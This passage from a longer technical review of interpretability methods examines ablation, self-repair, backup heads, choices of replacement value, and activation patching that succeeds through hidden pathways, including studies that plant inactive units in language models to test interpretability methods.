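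PoLar also has a router, a small network that chooses a route without access to the correct answer. Under the original conditions, Westerhoff and colleagues traced the router's whole benefit to repairing the format of the model's answers, and one fixed route repaired it better. When they used a prompt that already ensured the right format, the router's first choice in all six models was the normal order of layers.

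### Do the repeated layers reason?

Panuganti calls the blocks worth repeating "reasoning circuits", and Ng also describes them as circuits that carry out a complete operation. If these blocks are circuits, different search methods should find the same layers, but two methods gave different results for Qwen3-8B. Westerhoff and colleagues tried every block of consecutive layers and got the best result by repeating layers 18 to 22, near the middle. Panuganti's method, which predicts the location from activations, selects layers 8 to 10 and 33 to 35. Because the method ranks blocks, it will always rank one first, whether or not the model contains a circuit. Panuganti compared the ranking with the results of repeating different blocks in three models, but Qwen3-8B was not one of them.

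Ng had earlier argued that the middle layers work in groups that must run as a whole. But in Qwen3.5-27B, repeating layer 33 alone gave 87% of the gain from repeating the best block of eight layers. That layer could still be part of a larger circuit, but the result gives no reason to think the circuit must run as a whole.

The idea that middle layers are easier to repeat has better support. Ng, Chen and colleagues, and Westerhoff and colleagues all had their best results near the middle of larger models. Ng links this to a comparison of four short texts: a factual sentence and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. In the middle layers, a text's activations were more like those of its translation than like those of the other text in the same language. If neighbouring layers all work with such a shared representation, that would explain why the output of one can pass through an earlier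 one again without much damage, but it wouldn't show that the model reasons in these layers. Chen and colleagues saw their largest gains on questions that test knowledge, and describe the repeated block as refining knowledge instead.

A higher score can also have unrelated causes. Sukthanker and Cameron found that their smallest model often ran out of space before finishing an answer. A rule that stopped its reasoning in time raised the score of the version without a loop from 44% to 54%, a larger gain than the loop had produced. When both versions used the rule, the one with the loop scored about 2.5 points higher. They also found that many loops improved perplexity only by making an overconfident model less confident in all its predictions.

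## When a component matters and removing it shows little

A component may contribute to a model's output in normal use even if altering it has little effect. Skipping a layer often does a language model little harm, zeroing a group of units hardly changed a church image generated by StyleGAN2, and bending one word's attention map hardly changed many videos.

Removing a component that matters may barely change the model's output because of redundancy, meaning that other components already carry the same information or perform the same function. Another possible reason is self-repair, in which later components change their output to compensate for the removal. Comparing the remaining components' outputs before and after the removal can help distinguish the two, because self-repair requires at least one of those outputs to change and redundancy does not.

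### Work spread over many components

Redundancy often comes from many components that each contribute a little. Suppose a model's top answer scores 3 points above the runner-up, and ten attention heads each add 0.5 to the top answer's score. Removing one head leaves a lead of 2.5, so the answer stays the same, but removing seven changes it.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) describes such a case in models that answer questions about pictures. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the answer that the model's prior knowledge suggests over the one that the picture shows. Removing all 21 flipped some answers, but for 85.5% of those, removing any one head alone was not enough. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. Removing single heads still lowered the answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points, an effect that counting only flipped answers would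 have missed.

Information can also spread to other locations as it passes through a network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied image classifiers that rely on cues such as the water behind a bird. They ran each classifier on a picture and on a matched picture without the cue. Then, at one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the second run, and measured how much of the cue's effect this removed:

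withdrawability = (s − s_replaced) / (s − s_without)

Here s is the score of the predicted class for the original picture, s_replaced is the score after the replacement, and s_without is the score for the picture without the cue. If the cue raises the score from 5 to 8, a replacement that lowers it to 5.3 removes 90% of the effect, and one that lowers it to 7.7 removes 10%.

In 86% to 93% of cases, depending on the classifier and dataset, withdrawability dropped at some depth and stayed low. The median depth of this drop was between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. After that, the cue still influenced the answer, but no longer through its original location. Self-repair isn't needed to explain this, because the information could have reached other locations before the replacement. The network's design may also explain part of the result. Many vision transformers take their answer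 from a single summary position, so replacing the picture's own positions at the very end can't change the answer.

### Direct and total effects

Language models allow a more exact analysis. Because of the residual stream, the score a model gives a possible next word, called the word's logit, is nearly a sum of contributions from all the components. The sum would be exact if the final normalisation always divided the stream by the same number.

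McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish two effects of changing a component. The total effect is the change in the score when all later components are free to respond. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its normal output. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

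self-repair = total effect − direct effect

Suppose head A adds 2 to the right answer's score. Head B adds nothing while A is active, but 1.5 when A is gone.

| Run | Head A adds | Head B adds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A removed | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B removed | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing A has a direct effect of −2 and a total effect of −0.5, so the self-repair is −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5. Removing B alone changes nothing, which makes B look useless. But removing both has a total effect of −2, compared with −0.5 for removing A alone.

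A's importance is 2 if we want to explain where the score comes from in normal use, and 0.5 if we want to decide whether we can delete A to save computation. Reporting the 0.5 as A's contribution in normal use understates that contribution.

### The first measurements

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in the language model GPT-2 small that contributed more when the team removed the heads that normally supply a name. The team suspected this came from dropout, a training method that switches off units at random. McGrath and colleagues then found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

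They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with outputs that the same layer had produced on 15 other prompts. They then measured the score of the word that the intact model ranked highest.

For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the score by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though later layers also lost an input. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. For the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

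Late feed-forward layers also limited the drop in score. In the intact model they often lower the score of the leading word, and after the removal they lowered it less, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. If a head adds 1 to the score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, even though no other component has taken over the head's work.

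Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers. They tested several families of models on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's own contribution, so the correct word scored higher without the head.

They also found self-repair for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where only the final normalisation comes afterwards. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, removing it makes the stream smaller, and normalisation then amplifies whatever remains:

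change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · direct effect

S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it. For a word with a score of 10, a direct effect of −0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Normalisation has offset 0.19 of the loss without any other component responding. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough figure.

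### Backups in small and large models

Newer experiments confirm that backup heads protect the answer by responding when other heads are removed. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to GPT-2 small and prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". They measured the margin, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Removing the three heads that mainly supply the name lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers also kept the backup heads' outputs at their normal values, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

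Other components can only partly make up for the ones removed. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports on heads that look up information in the text. As the researchers masked more of these heads, others began to do the same job, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time they had masked 20.

Protection also weakens with size, at least on the name task. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. They split the damage from removing retrieval heads as follows:

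H = D − R − B − N

H is the fall in the margin, and D is the direct contribution of the removed heads. R is the part restored by suppression heads, which normally lower the answer's score but lower it less after the removal. B is the net response of all other components, and N is the effect of the final normalisation. When the removed contribution was 0.5, the smallest model compensated by about 0.55, so its margin rose slightly. In the largest model, about 0.38 of the loss remained.

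One reason is that the smaller model has more suppression to release. Its suppression heads normally lower the margin by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the largest model. To see how much each response mattered, Gupta and colleagues held selected heads at their normal outputs after a somewhat larger removal. The table gives the results for four of the models. A negative number means the margin rose.

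| Model | Contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with backups held | Fall with backups and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the 12B model, the net direct contribution of the responding heads rose by only 0.07, yet holding the selected backups fixed caused a further drop of 0.30. The responses of different heads may partly cancel in the sum. These results come from one task with templated prompts, but they mean that a removal that looks harmless in a small model can't be assumed harmless in a large one. They also suggest that, on this task, removing heads from a larger model gives a less misleading picture of what those heads contribute.

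### A reaction to damage, or a response that was always there

Head B's output might rise from 0 to 1.5 because B switches on when A fails, or because B always responds in proportion to the loss of A's signal. Removing A completely can't distinguish these possibilities, but halving A's output could. B would then add 0.75 if its response is proportional, but might still add nothing if it works as a switch.

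Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran a gradual test of this kind on four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their normal value (λ = 1) through the midpoint between true and false (λ = 0) to the value for the opposite verdict (λ = −1). At each step they measured how much each of 81 later parts, such as single neurons, contributed to the verdict. They fitted a straight line:

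contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the part contributes at the midpoint, and γ is its fixed response to the core signal. For 68 of the 81 parts, γ was reliably different from zero. It was negative for 52 of these, so they contributed more as the core signal weakened. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the contributions at two further steps with a median error of 9% of the part's range.

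Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is a response that already operates in the intact model, and that ablation reveals it rather than causes it. The backup heads in GPT-2 small seem to fit this account, since they already contributed 0.57 before ablation. Of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the name task, seven each followed a straight line with a negative slope.

The other three heads didn't, and the main experiment covers a single task. The researchers also chose the 81 parts because their weights linked them to words about truth and falsehood, so the proportion with negative slopes may not hold elsewhere. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest. The two findings are still compatible, because removing a head often shrinks the stream, while replacing a neuron's value with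 the one for the opposite verdict doesn't necessarily do so.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to partly oppose the output of the layer just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both outputs were equally large, the second would cancel about a fifth of the first. Doubling the earlier layer's output strengthened the opposition. Removing that output often made the next layer write partly in the missing direction.

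This opposition between neighbouring layers occurs on nearly all words in ordinary text and develops during training. But Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2, the model family in which researchers first identified backup heads, so it can't account for every case of self-repair.

### What to put in the component's place

A poor choice of replacement value can cause damage unrelated to lost information. Suppose a unit c outputs 3 on every input, so it carries no information about the input. A later unit computes ReLU(a + c − 3), where a comes from elsewhere and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

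| Value of a | Normal output (c = 3) | c set to 0 | c set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Zeroing c makes the later unit output 0 in both cases, so the information in a is lost. Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another, randomly chosen input. Both leave c at 3.

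Replacing a unit's output with its average can give the model a value that the unit never produces. For example, a unit that outputs either 0 or 4 may have an average of 2. Resampling avoids this problem but can insert false information. If a head carries the name "Mary" and we replace its output with the output from a prompt about Tom, the model may treat Tom as the answer, which can do more damage than removing the name. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls this spoofing and distinguishes it from deleting information.

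Their own method looks for the constant a* that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M_a(x), M(x))]

M(x) is the normal output for the input x, M_a(x) is the output with the component fixed at a constant a, L measures the difference between them, and E is the average over inputs. Fixing the component at a constant removes all the information it carries about the current input. Any other replacement unrelated to the input removes the same information, so if it does more damage, the extra damage must come from the replacement value.

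For the median component on the name task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. But it requires a separate search by gradient descent for each component and each task.

Ahmad and colleagues' scale helps explain why zero can be an extreme choice. If a core neuron outputs 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones, the midpoint is 5. Setting the neuron to 4 corresponds to λ = −1, but setting it to 0 corresponds to λ = −5, far outside the range where they found straight lines. Zeroing the neuron therefore greatly exaggerates its signal for "false", though a researcher may think of it as removing the signal.

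Optimal ablation corrects for exaggerated damage, but it doesn't prevent self-repair, which hides damage. Later components can still compensate for the ablated one, and the search for a replacement constant may even favour one that makes them compensate more. A low score under optimal ablation is therefore good evidence that the model can do without a component, but much weaker evidence that the component contributes little in normal use.

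### Ways to recover the hidden effect

Removing components in groups can expose both redundancy and self-repair. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, removing the three main heads and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. But it is hard to know which heads to group. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 possible pairs and 487,344 possible groups of three.

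Gong and colleagues narrow the search for backup heads by starting from a set of heads already known to matter. They measure the effect of ablating each other head twice, once with the known set present and once with it removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. For 141 candidates, this takes 284 evaluations. The method ranked a backup above an ordinary head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score based on the intact model alone. When they started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure was about 40%, so the result depends on removing the right heads.

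On other mechanisms, the ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.12. The method may therefore be much better at finding the backups in this well-studied circuit than at predicting repair in general.

Measuring direct effects takes less compute, because one normal run gives an estimate for every component. But it ignores the information a component supplies to later ones. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. Direct effects can also overstate a contribution. If a head adds 1 and a later neuron cancels 0.7 of it, the head's direct effect is 1, but only 0.3 remains in the output.

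Freezing later components at their normal outputs prevents them from compensating. If we freeze all of them, along with the final normalisation, only the direct effect remains. Freezing a few suspected backups shows how much their responses matter, but we have to know which ones to freeze. Freezing also combines a missing component with later outputs computed when it was present, and this combination may never occur naturally. In the 2.8B Pythia model, the margin fell by 1.77 with the backups and suppression heads frozen, although the removed heads had contributed only 0.89. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) shows that interventions can also work through pathways that natural inputs never activate.

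Activation patching, which copies in activations from another run, does not solve the problem either. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that its estimate for one component also includes interactions with the others. In GPT-2's name circuit, this can hide components whose importance depends on the state of others, or make them look more important than they are. The four runs in the table fully describe what each removal does for heads A and B, but a full description for ten heads would take 1,024 runs.

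## When a change works by a route the model never uses

Removing a component can hide what it does, but a change can also make a component seem to have a function that it doesn't have in normal use. This happens when the change produces the expected output through computation that natural inputs never trigger. When Broad and colleagues multiplied a group of units by 5, gabled roofs appeared on a church, and the roofs may have come from such computation.

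### Copying an activation from another run

Activation patching reduces this risk by inserting only values that the network has produced. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with prompts about landmarks. They run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the output of one component. Then they run it on "The Colosseum is in" and replace that component's output with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is. Multiplying an activation by 5 doesn't use a value from another run, so the result may fall outside the range that the network normally produces.

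Patching works in either direction between two prompts, and the direction can change the result. Suppose the output is m · b, where m comes from the component and b from the rest of the network, and both are 2 on the first prompt and 1 on the second. Copying m from the second prompt into the first lowers the output from 4 to 2, a change of 2. Copying it the other way raises the output from 1 to 2, a change of 1. For a head that supplies the name in GPT-2 small's name task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.29 points in one direction and 2.58 in the other.

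They also showed that this gap tends to grow with the distance between the original activation and its replacement. Their proof covers patching, but strong bends may have the same problem, because multiplying an activation by 5 moves it four times as far as setting it to zero.

### How ordinary interventions leave the natural range

Values from real runs can still form a combination that never occurs. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a circle. Suppose the natural activations of two units fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Among convex shapes, only a box whose sides are parallel to the axes avoids this,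 and units that vary together don't fill such a box.

The researchers then measured how far three common methods move language models' activations from natural ones. Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two classes of activations. A sparse autoencoder replaces an activation with its own reconstruction. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find directions in activation space that carry a chosen variable, then copies the activation along those directions only. All three methods produced activations that were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations was. Grant and colleagues stress that this alone doesn't make the methods invalid.

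### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A departure from the natural range is harmless, in Grant and colleagues' terms, if the later computation ignores it. If the next layer uses only the sum of two units, adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other changes nothing. More generally, if h is the activation, v the departure and W the next weights, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh whenever Wv = 0

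They call a departure "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the change. Their example is a circuit with four inputs and three hidden units:

unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to a class B activation should turn that activation into a class A one.

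| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both B activations become A, but the first gets its positive score entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural activation.

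Grant and colleagues then moved this altered activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations. The score fell back to zero, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the natural range. However, that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A activations. The circuit doesn't classify it as A either, and a point halfway between two natural activations isn't necessarily natural.

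A change can also be harmless in one context and not in another. In an extended version of the circuit, a separate context signal can produce a third class, C. The signal must be above 1.25 to do this in the unaltered circuit, but only above 0.75 after the change to the first B. Someone who tested the change only with context signals of 0.75 or below would notice nothing wrong.

A hidden pathway would undermine the conclusion that the altered units draw roofs in normal use, but not the finding that multiplying them by 5 makes roofs appear.

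### The dispute over dormant directions

Makelov and colleagues had described such a pathway two years earlier. In their toy network, an input x gives three hidden units the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose we patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to carry the input, but the third unit, which actually carries it, still has its old value.

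A similar case occurs in GPT-2 small's name task. Patching one whole feed-forward layer slightly increased the right name's lead, but patching only a direction that DAS found within that layer removed 46.7% of the lead. When the part of that direction that the next weights ignore was removed, the effect fell to 13.5%. The same test reduced the effect of a direction in the residual stream only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

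Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as a normal result of networks spreading information over many units. They point out that the feed-forward direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had measured the lead instead because counting flipped answers can miss a component that shares its signal with others.

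Wu and colleagues also argue that the test rejects genuine directions. In the toy network, patching the third unit gives 5, but patching only the part of that direction that the output weights use gives 1.8. The result is 1.8 only if that part is left at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using directions of length 1, and rescaling the part to that length gives 5 again. But with the same rescaling, the misleading direction also gives 5, so we can't tell from the toy network whether the test works.

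In a real model, nobody knows beforehand which successful patches use the model's normal computation, so this kind of argument is hard to settle.

### Planting pathways in four language models

Liu and Chen avoided this problem by planting their own hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Earlier benchmarks such as *InterpBench* (2024) use transformers built to contain a known circuit. Liu and Chen instead kept the computation of an ordinary pretrained model and added units that are inactive on every benchmark prompt. In one task, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

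A planted unit computes

a(x) = ReLU(u · z(x) − b)

b = max u · z(x) + δ

Here z(x) is the normalised input of a later feed-forward layer on prompt x, and u is a direction of length 1. The maximum is over all benchmark prompts, and δ is a margin of 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations. Suppose the maximum is 2 and δ is 0.2, so b is 2.2. The unit outputs zero on every benchmark prompt. An intervention that pushes u · z(x) to 3 makes the unit output 0.8, which can change the answer.

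Each altered model has 24 planted units. Half use directions along which natural activations vary a lot, so an intervention can trigger them by going too far in an ordinary direction. The other half use directions along which natural activations hardly vary. The pathways fall into four families, depending on where the units send their output.

| Family | Where the output goes |
|---|---|
| Silent | Straight into the residual stream, from new units |
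| Hijack | Into one existing neuron |
| Distributed | Into 64 existing neurons |
| In-range | Into 128 existing neurons, none of which may leave its natural range |

Examining single units can reveal the first three families, because in each of them at least one unit does something it never does on the benchmark prompts. In the fourth family, only the combination of activations is unnatural.

Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions of the following types.

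| Intervention | What it does |
|---|---|
| Full patch | Copies the whole activation at one word from a second prompt |
| Mean difference | Adds the average difference between the classes, multiplied by up to 5 |
| DAS | Copies along a direction learned on the unmodified model, with the change multiplied by 0.2 to 4 |
| Mixed DAS | Turns that direction partly towards a random natural one |
| DAS on the altered model | Learns the direction while the planted pathways are present |
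| Restricted DAS | Does the same, but without the main directions of natural variation or the direction that ordinary DAS found |

An intervention succeeds if the model gives the answer that belongs to the second prompt. Liu and Chen can switch off the planted pathways, so they can measure how much each success depends on those pathways. They call an intervention pathway-dominated if the pathways supply more than half of the answer's lead. A wrong-mechanism success is one that fails when the pathways are switched off.

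| Lead with pathways on | Lead with pathways off | Pathway-dominated | Wrong-mechanism success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | No | No |
| 4 | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| 4 | −1 | Yes | Yes |

### Distance from natural activations

The obvious way to detect a misleading success is to measure how far the altered activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried two detectors, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest. They scored each by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random misleading success as more suspicious than a random genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

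On the he-or-she task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, depending on the model and the family of pathways. On the verb task, neither exceeded 0.62. A score below 0.5 means that successes through the wrong mechanism tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

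The distances were better at picking out pathway-dominated interventions among all interventions, including those that failed, with scores of 0.53 to 0.84. They therefore carry some information about whether a hidden pathway is active, but not in the cases that matter most, which are the results a researcher would report as successes.

This limits what we can expect from methods that keep an altered activation close to natural ones. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes moving a language model's activation from "Tuesday" to "Friday". A path that follows the natural activations for days of the week gives more natural outputs than a straight line does. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on activations and uses it to keep altered activations close to the natural distribution.

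Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS for altered activations that stray from the average natural activation with the same meaning. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced this distance without lowering accuracy. But they warn that a hidden pathway can still be active when the activations are closer, and Liu and Chen's results support this warning.

### Checking the later layers

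Liu and Chen's own detector looks at what happens after the intervention. It first records the range of every later feed-forward neuron over natural prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. It then repeats the intervention while holding each neuron within its range. The score, called the hidden-pathway contribution (HPC), is

HPC = max(0, lead − lead with neurons held in range) / typical natural lead

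If an answer leads by 4 after the intervention but by only 1 with the neurons held in range, unnatural activity has added 3 to the lead. If the typical lead in natural answers is also 3, the HPC is (4 − 1)/3 = 1, meaning that unnatural activity added as much as the whole of a typical lead.

Among successful interventions, this detector scored 0.82 to 1.00 on the three visible families in every model. Part of that success is built in, because holding a planted silent unit in its natural range means setting it to zero, which is almost what Liu and Chen do to label the results. They call these families a sanity check and regard the in-range pathways as the real test.

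On in-range pathways, the same detector scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. To see why, suppose two neurons each range from 0 to 1, but natural inputs only ever activate one at a time. The state (1, 1) passes both range checks, although natural inputs never produce it.

A second version first moves the whole pattern of later activations towards the most similar natural patterns. It scored 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on the verb task in Qwen, but on the he-or-she task it scored 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2. No detector in the study works reliably on pathways of this kind.

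### Searches that find the hidden route

A method that searches for a successful intervention is especially likely to find a shortcut. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the he-or-she task were pathway-dominated. On the verb task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2, probably because the model's own signal was easier to use. In Qwen, it was 47% to 76%.

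Success is then poor evidence that DAS has found the model's own mechanism. The same concern applies to any bend chosen by searching for a desired output, including the trained modules that turned butterflies into robots.

Penalising unnatural activity in later layers helped in GPT-2, the only model where Liu and Chen tried it. In a matched comparison on the he-or-she task, the share of DAS successes that came mainly from the visible pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate dropped only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Even with the penalty, when DAS was restricted so that it couldn't use the genuine directions, at least 92% of its remaining successes on this task still came mainly from the visible pathways.

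### The same check on unmodified models

Planted pathways show that a method can be fooled, but not how often this happens in practice. To find out, Liu and Chen ran their detector on the unmodified models and measured what share of successes had an HPC above 1. For full patches, mean differences and the two unrestricted kinds of DAS, the share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and zero in Qwen.

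In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times over three tasks when it had to avoid only the largest direction of natural variation and the direction that ordinary DAS had found. Even so, none of these successes had an HPC above 1, probably because the genuine signal extends over more than those two directions.

Qwen was the exception, with an HPC above 1 in about 30% of restricted-DAS successes on the verb task (49 of 154 with one main direction off limits, 47 of 155 with four) and 12% to 14% on the he-or-she task. In all the suspect cases, the change was made at the last word of the prompt and drove normally active neurons outside their usual range. Without planted pathways, Liu and Chen can't confirm that these answers came from a mechanism the model never uses. Holding neurons in range can itself trigger self-repair in later layers, which distorts the measurement.

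The low figures are evidence only against pathways that are visible in single units. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the successes that worked by the wrong mechanism through visible families of pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that worked through in-range pathways. The check also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last word, so it would miss a hidden route through attention.

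### From patching to bending

The scaled interventions are the closest to bending. Liu and Chen multiplied some of the DAS changes by up to 4, using directions learned before the pathways existed. On the he-or-she task, between 31% and 77% of the successes were still pathway-dominated when the pathways were visible. So a direction that works properly at its normal strength can trigger a hidden route when scaled up. The percentages don't apply to ordinary models, because Liu and Chen designed many of the pathways to respond to this kind of overshoot.

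Amplifying an activation is also different from adding a direction to it. Suppose an activation is (10, 1) and the average difference between two classes is (0, 1). Adding five times the difference gives (10, 6), which changes only the number that distinguishes the classes. Multiplying the activation by 5 gives (50, 5), which changes both numbers but keeps their proportion. If a normalisation layer follows, it may completely undo the multiplication, but not the addition.

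Liu and Chen did not test rotation, reflection or thresholding, which could be harder to check. Rotating an activation map by 90 degrees moves its values without changing them, so they all stay in their natural range and only their arrangement may be new. The zeros and ones left by thresholding may also be ordinary values for the unit, but they form a pattern with unusually hard edges. If activations in the later layers also stay within their natural ranges, these changes would be the kind of case where the detector did worst.

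Someone could adapt the detector to the church with the new roofs by collecting unaltered pictures of churches with large gabled roofs, recording the range of every later unit in them, and repeating the multiplication by 5 with those units held in range. If the roofs disappeared, they probably depended on activity that doesn't occur in natural pictures of such roofs. If the roofs stayed, they could still depend on an unnatural combination of values that are each in range.

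### No planted benchmark for image generators

Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues were already patching image generators in 2018. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, they copied the values of selected channels from the run that produced one picture into the run that produced another. They then grouped the channels by which pixels changed. In a face generator, this gave three groups, for the background, the face and the hair. When they repeated the grouping on partly different sets of channels, more than 90% of the labels agreed.

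Besserve and colleagues call an intervention "faithful" if the unaltered generator could have made the resulting picture, and they warn that a large value may saturate later neurons. This condition is useful, but it concerns only the output. In Grant and colleagues' circuit, the first altered B activation also gave an ordinary score for class A, but it did so through a unit that normally never contributes to that score.

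*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) comes closest to planting a pathway in a vision model. It describes hidden circuits added to an image classifier, which corrupt feature visualisations, the synthetic pictures that researchers use to show what a unit responds to, but leave the classifier's accuracy intact. The study also found that these pictures and natural photographs mostly take different paths through a network. But a classifier doesn't generate pictures, and the study didn't use the circuits to test altered activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that research on how diffusion models work lacks quantitative frameworks for validation. There seems to be no benchmark with planted pathways for image, video or sound generators.

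Researchers could probably build a test case in a GAN by adding a unit to a church generator that stays at zero for 100,000 random latent codes but draws a door when pushed past a threshold. They would then apply multiplication, rotation and thresholding to earlier layers, once with the unit enabled and once with it disabled. Any door that appeared only with the unit enabled would be known to come from a route the model doesn't normally use. They could use a fresh set of latent codes to test whether the unit stays silent in normal use. This would be a stricter check than Liu and Chen's, who set their thresholds on the same prompts they later altered.
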